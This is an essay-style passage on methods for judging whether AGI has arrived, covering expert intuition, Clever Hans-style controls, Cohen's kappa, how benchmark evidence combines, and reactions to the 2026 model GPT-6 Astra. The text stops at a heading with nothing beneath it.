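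In the same discussion, Richard Loosemore agreed with Goertzel that a small change to the design of a mind can wreck its performance. Goertzel thought that careful analysis could find a workable design, which his team would then tune. Loosemore expected the tuning to get stuck at points where no small change would improve the system. He preferred to stay as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because evolution had already produced a working example. Both men had thought about the problem for years, but they were relying on intuition, and an outsider had no good way to choose between them.

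*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 conclusion by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that expert intuition is reliable if the field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Chess players get this feedback because they soon find out whether a plan was bad. AI researchers may get it when they predict which training runs will fail, but nobody has watched a series of projects reach AGI and learned which early signs to look for.

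Rohrer adds that people naturally overestimate the tools they know best, especially those they helped create, and underestimate unfamiliar ones. He also warns that researchers may be tempted to recommend benchmarks on which their own systems are likely to do well.

### Progress measured by a theory

A developer can do better than a hunch by measuring progress against a theory, although Goertzel conceded that the measurement counts only as far as people trust the theory. Builders reason the same way when they say a bridge is half finished, because they have a plan that everyone trusts.

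Suppose an AGI developer's theory calls for ten components, and five of them now work as specified. An outsider thinks the theory has a 20% chance of being right, and that the components are useless if it is wrong. The outsider should be at most 20% confident that the project is halfway to AGI. Testing the five components more carefully can't raise that figure above 20%, because the doubt is about the theory.

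To persuade an outsider further, the developer needs evidence for the theory itself. The best evidence is a successful prediction that people who reject the theory wouldn't have made. For example, the developer might predict that adding a sixth component, built for memory, will double the system's score on a planning task. If the score doubles, the outsider has a reason to take the theory more seriously. If the developer explains the improvement only afterwards, the outsider has much less reason to do so, because a flexible theory can explain almost any result.

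### What a working program demonstrates

In their 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in 1976, Newell and Simon defended learning from a handful of cases. They argued that each new program is an experiment, and that researchers can examine its structure and relate it to its behaviour. If a theorem-proving program stalls because the number of possible steps grows too quickly, researchers can find the flaw by running the program a few times and inspecting it, without building 100 copies and comparing them statistically.

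This argument defends two kinds of conclusion well. A single success shows that a mechanism is sufficient for some behaviour, and a few failures can show why a mechanism doesn't work. The argument is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training rather than on steps a programmer wrote. Reading those numbers doesn't reveal a flaw the way reading a theorem prover's code could. The model may also answer the same question differently on another run, so a few runs are less informative.

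People can disagree about what a program has demonstrated even when the program is easy to read. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. If a programmer calls the main loop UNDERSTAND, the program appears to understand something merely because of the name. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that the program understood anything. One of his examples was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose name, he thought, had caused needless excitement.

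His suggestion still works well. With neutral names, "the planner consults its long-term memory and forms a goal" becomes "module A reads file B and writes a line in file C", and the reader has to ask what the program then managed to do. Tests should also have neutral names. BBQ is known as a test of bias, but models' scores on it looked more like their scores on reasoning. A tester who had known it only as "Test 17" might have noticed this sooner.

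McDermott's objection doesn't show that any particular program lacks understanding. It removes one bad reason for thinking that the program has it.

### Laws of qualitative structure

Newell and Simon also defended general claims that contain no numbers. They observed that every science describes the basic nature of what it studies, and that these descriptions are always qualitative. They called them laws of qualitative structure. Biologists say that living things consist of cells, and geologists say that the Earth's surface consists of huge moving plates. Chemistry had the doctrine that elements are made of small, uniform particles, and medicine had the germ theory of disease.

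These qualitative laws can be vague or have exceptions and still be very useful. The original cell doctrine didn't specify what was inside a cell. Many diseases aren't caused by germs, but the germ theory told doctors what kind of cause to look for. Atoms come in a few simple varieties, so chemists soon turned atomism into a quantitative theory. Cells and germs vary so much that the qualitative ideas about them remained important in their own right. Newell and Simon thought no single elementary thing accounts for intelligence, so the study of intelligence may well stay closer to biology than to chemistry in this respect.

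Newell and Simon proposed a law, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that builds and changes structures made of symbols, which can stand for objects or for processes that the machine can carry out. According to the hypothesis, such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. No demonstration at the time could support such a broad claim, because a program that proves theorems, for example, shows only that one arrangement of symbols is sufficient for proving theorems.

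Newell and Simon chose only laws that had succeeded, so their historical examples show that a qualitative claim can be scientifically important, but not that a new one is true. Doctors once explained disease by an imbalance among four bodily fluids. That theory was also short, general and qualitative, but it was wrong.

Their account of plate tectonics suggests how to tell the difference. Geologists accepted the theory only after it had explained many details that fitted together, such as the matching plants, animals and rock layers of West Africa and north-eastern South America. Anyone could check those matches without accepting the theory. A qualitative law about intelligence, such as the cognitive synergy hypothesis, needs similar support from facts that sceptics can check.

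A hypothesis also needs to rule something out. Newell and Simon said that theirs could be false, and that only evidence about the world could settle the matter. If language models are generally intelligent, they look like a counterexample to the claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence, since a trained network consists of numbers rather than symbols that somebody defined. A defender could reply that the network runs on a general-purpose computer, which Newell and Simon thought closely resembled a symbol system. But that would make the hypothesis true of every program, so it would no longer help anyone decide which programs to build. A defender could also reply that analysis will eventually find symbols inside the network, which is at least a prediction.

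### Inferring intelligence from achievements

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the most prominent recent argument of this informal kind in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four academics, from fields including philosophy, linguistics and computer science, concluded that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

According to the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues think that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but that people can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have it and pocket calculators don't. We also judge other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same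 standard to machines, so they didn't propose a decisive test.

Chen and colleagues used three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two levels.

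Philosophers call this form of argument inference to the best explanation. A detective who finds muddy footprints, a broken window and an empty safe infers a burglary because it explains all three better than anything else. The strength of the argument depends on how the proposed explanation compares with others, so most of the critics offered an alternative.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, used the old example of a machine that looks up its replies in an enormous table, which lists a good reply to every possible typed message. The machine would converse well, but nobody would call it intelligent. The example refutes the idea that intelligence simply is good behaviour. It isn't a serious explanation of how any real machine behaves, because such a table is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ different strings of 20 words, far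 more than there are atoms in the Earth.

Maudlin replied that the size of the table doesn't matter, because language models show that an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller. But his disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about whether language models are intelligent, so he can't assume that they aren't.

His stronger point is that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including where the behaviour came from. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if you know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good essay is better evidence about a student who wrote it in an empty room than about one who had a phone. A model's training is relevant too, and taking it into account isn't a bias.

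Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argued that language models were trained to predict text statistically, and that this known mechanism is enough to explain what they do. Vannacci added that we know of no such rival explanation for human cognitive behaviour. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the mechanism couldn't fully account for the machine's behaviour.

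No machine could meet that standard. Every computer's mechanism fully explains its behaviour, and the same is presumably true of brains. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every thought by the activity of neurons. "It predicts text" is also a rather thin explanation, since it describes what the training rewarded but not how the trained network predicts text. Vannacci concedes that the network's complexity makes its steps hard to retrace.

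In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, some commenters argued that language models interpolate, filling in gaps between their training examples, and can't extrapolate to anything really new. Another commenter replied that when data have very many dimensions, almost every new input falls outside the range of the examples, so the distinction is hard to apply. Researchers had also found circuits inside models that pick up new patterns from the prompt, which are hard to explain as interpolation.

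The interpolation theory at least led to a prediction, since one of its defenders saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models. That prediction failed when OpenAI's model produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, so this rival explanation is weaker than it was in February. Someone could still defend the theory by calling the proof an interpolation between known techniques, but they would then have to say which proof wouldn't count as one.

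Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a second reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* points out that the same behaviour can come from different processes. It describes a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

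Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the underlying process. Their own example suggests that it can give some, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, including how the answers changed when the evidence got worse. Matching answers under one set of conditions are weak evidence of a matching process, but the evidence becomes much stronger if the answers match under many well-chosen conditions.

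Part of the dispute is about definitions, and no evidence will resolve that part. Daniel Story noted at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues begin by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They later dismiss the requirement of a body as biased towards humans, although controlling a body is one of the things human minds do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another.

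### Arguing a case

Rohrer wrote that until someone defines biological fidelity concretely, arguing that an AI design is faithful to biology is more like making a legal argument than a scientific one, because nobody can conclusively resolve a difference of opinion. He thought such arguments mostly exposed the technical biases of the people making them.

Rohrer meant this as a criticism, and it fits the exchange in *Nature* fairly well. But courts have procedures that make their decisions on disputed evidence less arbitrary, and researchers can use similar ones. Each side must state its claims, the other side can examine the evidence and challenge it, and the judge gives reasons that a higher court can review.

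Engineers already use informal judgement to argue that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for such arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The paper also describes a problem that applies to judging AGI. AI systems often lack a stable set of right answers, so people have to compare them with an existing system or rely on expert consensus.

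Suppose a researcher spends a week with a new model and reports that it picks up unfamiliar work like a good new colleague. Nobody can check this as it stands. The researcher could restate it as a claim that, after one correction, the model avoids the same kind of mistake on a new task. The evidence would be the transcripts, and the argument would be that people who learn jobs quickly do so largely by generalising from corrections. A critic could then accept the transcripts but reject the argument, perhaps because new colleagues also have to notice mistakes that nobody points out.

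Stating a vague concept precisely is hard. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared three specifications each of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, two written by AI and one they had drawn from a published paper. An expert in each subject spent about 15 hours scoring all three from 1 to 5. The specifications drawn from published papers scored 1 or 2 for clarity, connection to observable things, and fine distinctions. One of the AI specifications of digital empathy scored 4, 4 and 3 on the same criteria.

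This is a small study. Each concept had only one expert, who was also a co-author, and the researchers may have lost some detail when they put the published definitions into their format. But general intelligence is at least as contested as empathy, so an off-the-cuff definition of it is unlikely to do any better.

### Clever Hans and other rival explanations

Once the claim is clear, the researcher should look for other explanations for the evidence. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at a 2025 AI conference, retells the best-known example, the story of a horse.

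Clever Hans was a horse who became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers from their music. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. By 1907 Pfungst had worked out that the horse was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. The questioners didn't know they were making these changes, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

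Sending the trainer away was a reasonable control for cheating on his part, but it couldn't detect a signal that every questioner gave by accident.

People can help a language model by accident too. A researcher who knows the right answer may ask "are you sure?" only after a wrong one, and stop as soon as the model gets it right. The transcript then ends in success partly because the researcher chose when to stop. In the example of the new colleague, someone could guard against this by writing all the corrections in advance and having another person deliver them without knowing the answers. In half of the sessions, that person would instead give an unrelated correction of the same length. If the model improves just as much in those sessions, the real corrections weren't responsible, and the model may just do better on a second attempt.

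Even careful researchers can miss a rival explanation. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. Their controls included a check on whether the babies just preferred upward movement.

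In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top with the helper. When they varied which scene included the bounce, the babies tended to choose the character from that scene, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly between the two characters. The original researchers replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

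A control can rule out only an explanation that somebody has thought of. People who doubt the result are the most likely to think of other explanations, so a researcher who wants a judgement to withstand criticism should give them the materials. Mitchell thinks this exchange between researchers and sceptics is common in psychology and too rare in AI.

Her own group looked for alternative explanations of success on ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style grid puzzles that each involve one basic concept, such as inside and outside. They asked people and three AI models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules were wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. Some relied on the numbers that stood for the colours.

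A tester who marked only the grids would therefore have overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts. The reverse also happened. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they misjudged its size. Mitchell describes this as the difference between competence and performance. (These models date from 2025, so the percentages say little about the best ones now, but the method is as useful as ever.)

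### Keeping the judges honest

Researchers should also fix their criteria before they see the results. Suppose a model turns a correction into a rule that is slightly too broad. Someone who decides whether that counts as learning only after reading the transcript will tend to say yes for a favourite model and no for a rival. Goldfarb and colleagues avoided a version of this problem when they built automated judges. Once the experts had settled how to label the answers, the developers could adjust the judge to match the labels but not change the labels.

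It helps if the judges don't know which system they are judging, but full blinding is often impossible. Agarwal and colleagues found that experts could recognise each method's style, so they put the specifications in random order instead. A tester could also mix in transcripts from people and older models, then ask the judges to guess each one's source. If they guess well, the blinding has failed, and readers should treat the ratings with more caution.

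The judges should give their ratings before they talk to one another. Otherwise five opinions may really be the opinion of whoever spoke first.

A complete record matters just as much, because showing only selected attempts can make a poor system look excellent. Suppose a robot makes coffee successfully in 10% of attempts. If its developers film 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so they will very probably have a genuine film of a success to show. Viewers need to know about the other attempts to judge how reliable the robot is.

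Failures are also informative. Mitchell recommends that a researcher whose model scores 88% look closely at the 12% it got wrong. She cites work showing that GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was an unusual piece of text, even though the task was no harder. This pattern came from its training to predict text, and the average score would not have shown it.

### Getting more out of experts

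Sometimes the best available evidence is what experienced people think, and then how a researcher asks them makes a big difference. Goldfarb and colleagues note a long line of research in which simple mechanical rules often did better than clinicians' unstructured judgement. They take this as a reason to turn expert judgement into an explicit procedure.

They begin by interviewing experts, showing them actual answers written by AI and asking what they noticed in each answer, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their minds. The interviews bring out criteria that experts use but don't write down. A commenter at Leiter Reports said that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because the models learn from published opinions, which leave out some of the judges' real reasons.

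A small group then turns the interviews into written standards, and a mostly different set of experts applies them to new answers. If their disagreements show that a standard is ambiguous, the small group rewrites it. If the standard is clear but reasonable experts still differ, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

The Delphi method handles disagreement among experts in rounds. The experts answer separately, a moderator summarises their answers and reasons, and the experts reconsider. Agarwal and colleagues simulated such a discussion with AI agents as the experts. This may produce useful ideas, but the agents were all the same model, so their agreement shouldn't count as agreement among independent experts.

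Goldfarb and colleagues tested their approach on AI answers about the news. Two experts applied the standards to answers the developers had held back for the test. The researchers measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They compared the automated judge with the experts' consensus using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the judge raises false alarms or misses cases.

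| What they judged | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Automated judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality, first figure | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source quality, second figure | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The judge also did much better on source quality than leading models that hadn't been calibrated to the experts. This is encouraging, but some of the authors work for Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The two columns also aren't comparable, because F1 doesn't correct for chance. If 90% of items belong to a category, a judge that puts every item in it without looking gets an F1 of about 0.95.

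News answers are also easier to judge than AGI, because experts on sources can find out that a newspaper got a story wrong. An expert panel on AGI could use the same procedure and reach stable, well-explained verdicts, but its members would still lack the feedback that makes intuition reliable.

### When two judges agree

Simple percentage agreement has the same weakness as F1. Suppose two judges read 100 transcripts of the new model and say, for each one, whether the model applied the correction to the new task. They both say yes to 45 and no to 35. They disagree on the other 20, with each judge saying yes to ten, so they agree on 80%.

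Some of that agreement would occur even if they ignored the transcripts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each judge says yes. Here each judge says yes 55 times and no 45 times. By chance they would both say yes in 0.55 × 0.55 of cases and both say no in 0.45 × 0.45, which makes pₑ = 0.505. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. The judges achieved about 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

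Now suppose they both say yes to 90 transcripts and disagree on ten, again evenly split. Agreement has risen to 90%, but each judge now says yes 95 times, so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both say no | 35 | 0 |
| Only the first judge says yes | 10 | 5 |
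| Only the second judge says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.05 |

In the second set, each judge found five failures, but they agreed on none of them. Their 90% agreement is therefore no evidence that they can recognise a failure, though it doesn't prove that they can't. The model may have done well in nearly every transcript, leaving too few failures to test the judges on. Adding transcripts in which the model, or a weaker one, probably failed would show whether the judges pick out the same failures.

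Kappa suits this example because the same two judges rate every transcript. *Measurement Without Validity* explains that panels with more or changing members need other statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as kappa or alpha. The papers were hand-picked, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. The author and three language models checked each paper separately, and their alpha on this question was 0.834.

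High agreement doesn't make a judgement valid. Two language models may give the same ratings because they learned from similar text, and two researchers may do so because they had the same teacher. If both judges of the new model are impressed by confident prose, they will agree with each other and misjudge the same transcripts. The investigators who examined the horse Clever Hans in 1904 also agreed, and another investigator who shared their opinion wouldn't have revealed their mistake. Pfungst found it by having people ask the horse questions whose answers they didn't know.

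## Joining separate results into a claim that AGI has arrived

Anyone who says AGI has arrived is combining several pieces of evidence, since no single test or expert opinion is enough. The combination can be wrong even if each piece is sound.

People who validate exams can check such combinations with a method that Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, set out in 2013. The tester writes down the conclusion, every inference that leads to it from the score, and what each inference assumes, and must then support each inference with its own evidence.

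Suppose a company sends an employee to its Paris office because she scored 90% on a French exam. The company assumes that she would do about as well on another version of the exam, that people who do well on it can hold a conversation, and that conversational French is enough for the job. A second version of the exam would test the first assumption but wouldn't show whether conversational French is enough for the job.

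Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. A long argument can also be doubtful even if every step is fairly strong. If an argument has five steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### Two good studies that don't add up

Kane's method assumes that the inferences form a chain. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that evidence about AI often doesn't form one, because a developer runs the benchmark, a customer tests the product, and someone else combines the results.

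In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant material. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos from an application that finds its own material. Together, these results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the first study didn't test the search for cases and the second counted only fabricated citations. If the application missed an important case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the memo revealed the omission, a fifth of the final memos would be defective even though both percentages were still true.

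The example is invented, but companies have made a similar mistake. Some sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation in which Magesh and colleagues found that tools from two leading companies produced hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds's audit compares the two sides of each join on five points. The table applies the audit to one of the inferences people drew in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and they concluded that it could do what an ordinary adult can.

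| Point of comparison | What ARC Prize tested | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Astra with software that preserved its reasoning | Astra in whatever form people use it |
| Population | 55 unpublished puzzle games | Practically everything adults do with their minds |
| Conditions | Fixed rules, no chance and no hurry | Interruptions, bad luck and conflicting goals |
| Outcome | Levels finished, and how few actions they took | Good work, including when mistakes are costly |
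| Period | One game at a time, in September 2026 | Weeks or years of continuous work |

A difference on any of these points doesn't make the conclusion false, but somebody has to show that the difference is harmless.

Two studies can match on all five points and still mislead when someone combines them. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the quality of its draft memo and Z the quality of the memo after a lawyer has reviewed it. Then

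P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), where the sum is over every possible draft quality d.

The usual mistake is to replace P(Z | D, B) with P(Z | D), the average effect of review on drafts of a given quality. Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts. The system with the higher benchmark score produces ten defective drafts, all of which leave out important cases, and reviewers catch five of them. The other produces 40, all with invented citations, and reviewers catch every one. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts overall, or 90%. Someone who applied this average to both systems would expect one defective final memo from the higher-scoring system and four from the other, when the higher-scoring system actually produces five and the other produces none.

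### Separate support for the same claim

Reynolds calls it composition when one study's conclusion is a premise of the next. If scores on unfamiliar games predicted how fast systems learn a job, and that speed predicted the quality of their work a year later, the two findings could form a chain. In convergence, several findings independently support the same claim. For example, a high game score, a high mathematics score and a favourable expert opinion might each suggest that a model reasons well.

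Most of the evidence for Astra is convergent. Convergent evidence can make a strong case, as long as the findings don't share a weakness. If a model does well on three tests because they all use short tasks with clear answers, the third test adds little to the first.

Sometimes a tester can skip the claim about general ability. Reynolds calls this replacement. A law firm that wants to use Astra can try it on a sample of its own cases. A good result supports using Astra for similar cases at that firm, whether or not Astra is an AGI.

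Reynolds applies the same reasoning to general capability, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the odd hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Finding more green emeralds before that date can't separate the two. Similarly, success in law, mathematics and programming fits the hypothesis that a model is general, but also the hypothesis that it does well on short tasks in familiar formats. A tester couldn't learn which is right by adding ten more subjects in the same format, but might by setting a long task in an unfamiliar one.

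He concludes that adding subjects to a test broadens what the tester has observed but doesn't show how far the result extends beyond those observations. Separate findings can support a wider claim if someone tests the links between them, but the conclusion is then "as broad as the composed path and no broader".

Reynolds describes a real example of this problem, in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological tests designed for people. The scores correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behavior in matching tasks, the rankings for sexism and racism ran opposite to the test scores.

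This standard allows ambitious claims as long as the evidence is equally broad, though a critic might say it is impossible to meet because no finite set of tests covers everything a person can do. Employers don't audit new employees this way, but they already know a great deal about how human abilities go together. They have much less reason to assume that a machine's abilities go together in the same way. A more practical limitation is that nobody has yet studied whether evaluators who use the audit make better decisions.

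### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. At a briefing for journalists, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he also thought people might look back on Astra as the moment AGI was created. He was more direct in an interview that the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

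When a journalist at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer had a role in the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he said Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that gave the number as 300,000. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but not to think he was wrong.

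The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered Huang the unusual criterion of whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI" and added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). If AGI had arrived by March, it came before Astra, unless Huang meant something different by the term in September.

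Brockman had earlier come closer to stating a criterion. In a podcast interview summarised in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he predicted that AGI would come within a couple of years and could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is relevant to this criterion, but whether it amounts to "almost any" task depends partly on how well people do on the same test.

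"The AGI era" can also be read as a claim about history. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares it to the start of the smartphone era, when the first phones lacked most of the features people now expect. On this reading, Astra needn't be an AGI for the claim to be true, but nobody can check the claim until later. This reading doesn't fit Brockman's remark that "we're there" or Huang's post.

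### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. It began by stating that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Its list includes the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot student, the employment test and psychological batteries. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from its design, and tests of how long a system can work on its own. Other entries cover Atari games, robots that handle objects in varied settings, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery.

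The comparison includes direct results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and several other modern benchmarks. These include the computer-use score; 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. It says that Astra was not directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. None of these scores comes from testing a robot in a kitchen or a system as a student through a whole course.

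Astra might fail the Turing test even though it is more capable than GPT-5, which passed. The result depends heavily on the prompt, and knowing too much can give a machine away, so a more capable model could do worse unless somebody told it how to behave. Testing Astra directly would be fairly cheap.

### Ten tasks and a bet

The Society also included ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed in December 2024 that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

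| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

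The bet has sensible rules. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, though developers may adapt a system to a task at moderate cost. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible, even if nobody has attempted it. To succeed at the last task, a system has to convert the proofs in all 20 papers.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that it was a genuine advance, according to several reports, but that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus complaining after Huang's post that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an anonymous news digest, reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two of the tasks, but such a digest is weak evidence of what he said.

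Marcus was right that Huang hadn't defined his claim, but the ten tasks are much less useful for showing that the claim was false. Only six are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that succeeds at eight must manage at least two of the four hardest, which hardly any human could do. Although passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, failing is almost no evidence against it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is a human-level AGI, and that 5% of such AGIs would pass. Even if no other system could pass, a failure would lower the judge's estimate only to about 49%.

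Forrester, a consultancy, similarly complains that critics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. It also notes that Marcus helped develop a definition of AGI before he turned to the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues based their battery on that definition, and a score for Astra on the battery would have been more relevant to Huang's claim.

### The case for the claim

Astra did well on two very different kinds of test, advanced mathematics and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A model could do well at mathematics because it had seen a great deal of it, but that is a much weaker explanation for Astra's efficient play in the games. Critics had often said that machines couldn't learn unfamiliar things efficiently. General ability is a natural explanation for both results, and someone who thinks Astra is narrow has to explain them another way, along with its scores in programming,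 browsing and professional work.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had already called the language models of 2023 AGI, argues that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He accepts that language is a separate faculty in people, since some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics. But he tells Musser that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, Astra is certainly an AGI, but so were models that could barely write a coherent essay, because his definition requires breadth but no particular level of skill.

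Forrester also concluded that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. It had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. At the first of its four stages, "competent" AGI, the software would work under close supervision within a specific domain. Forrester judged that Astra builds tools, can learn within a session and collaborates, though rather unreliably, and called it barely competent.

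Fixing the criteria in advance was a strength because it kept Forrester from adjusting them to fit Astra. But a system that works well only within one domain under close supervision would be narrow by most definitions. Forrester also combined two results by mentioning the software that Astra wrote during the games alongside Astra's score of 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that software in a separate setup where Astra could run code, so it shows that Astra can build tools, but not that it did so under the conditions that produced the score.

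The claim's defenders can also say that critics ask more of machines than of people. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but intelligent adults also make silly mistakes and fall for optical illusions that wouldn't fool a simple program. A few odd failures don't show that a system lacks general intelligence, unless they reveal a gap that affects much of what it does.

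### The case against

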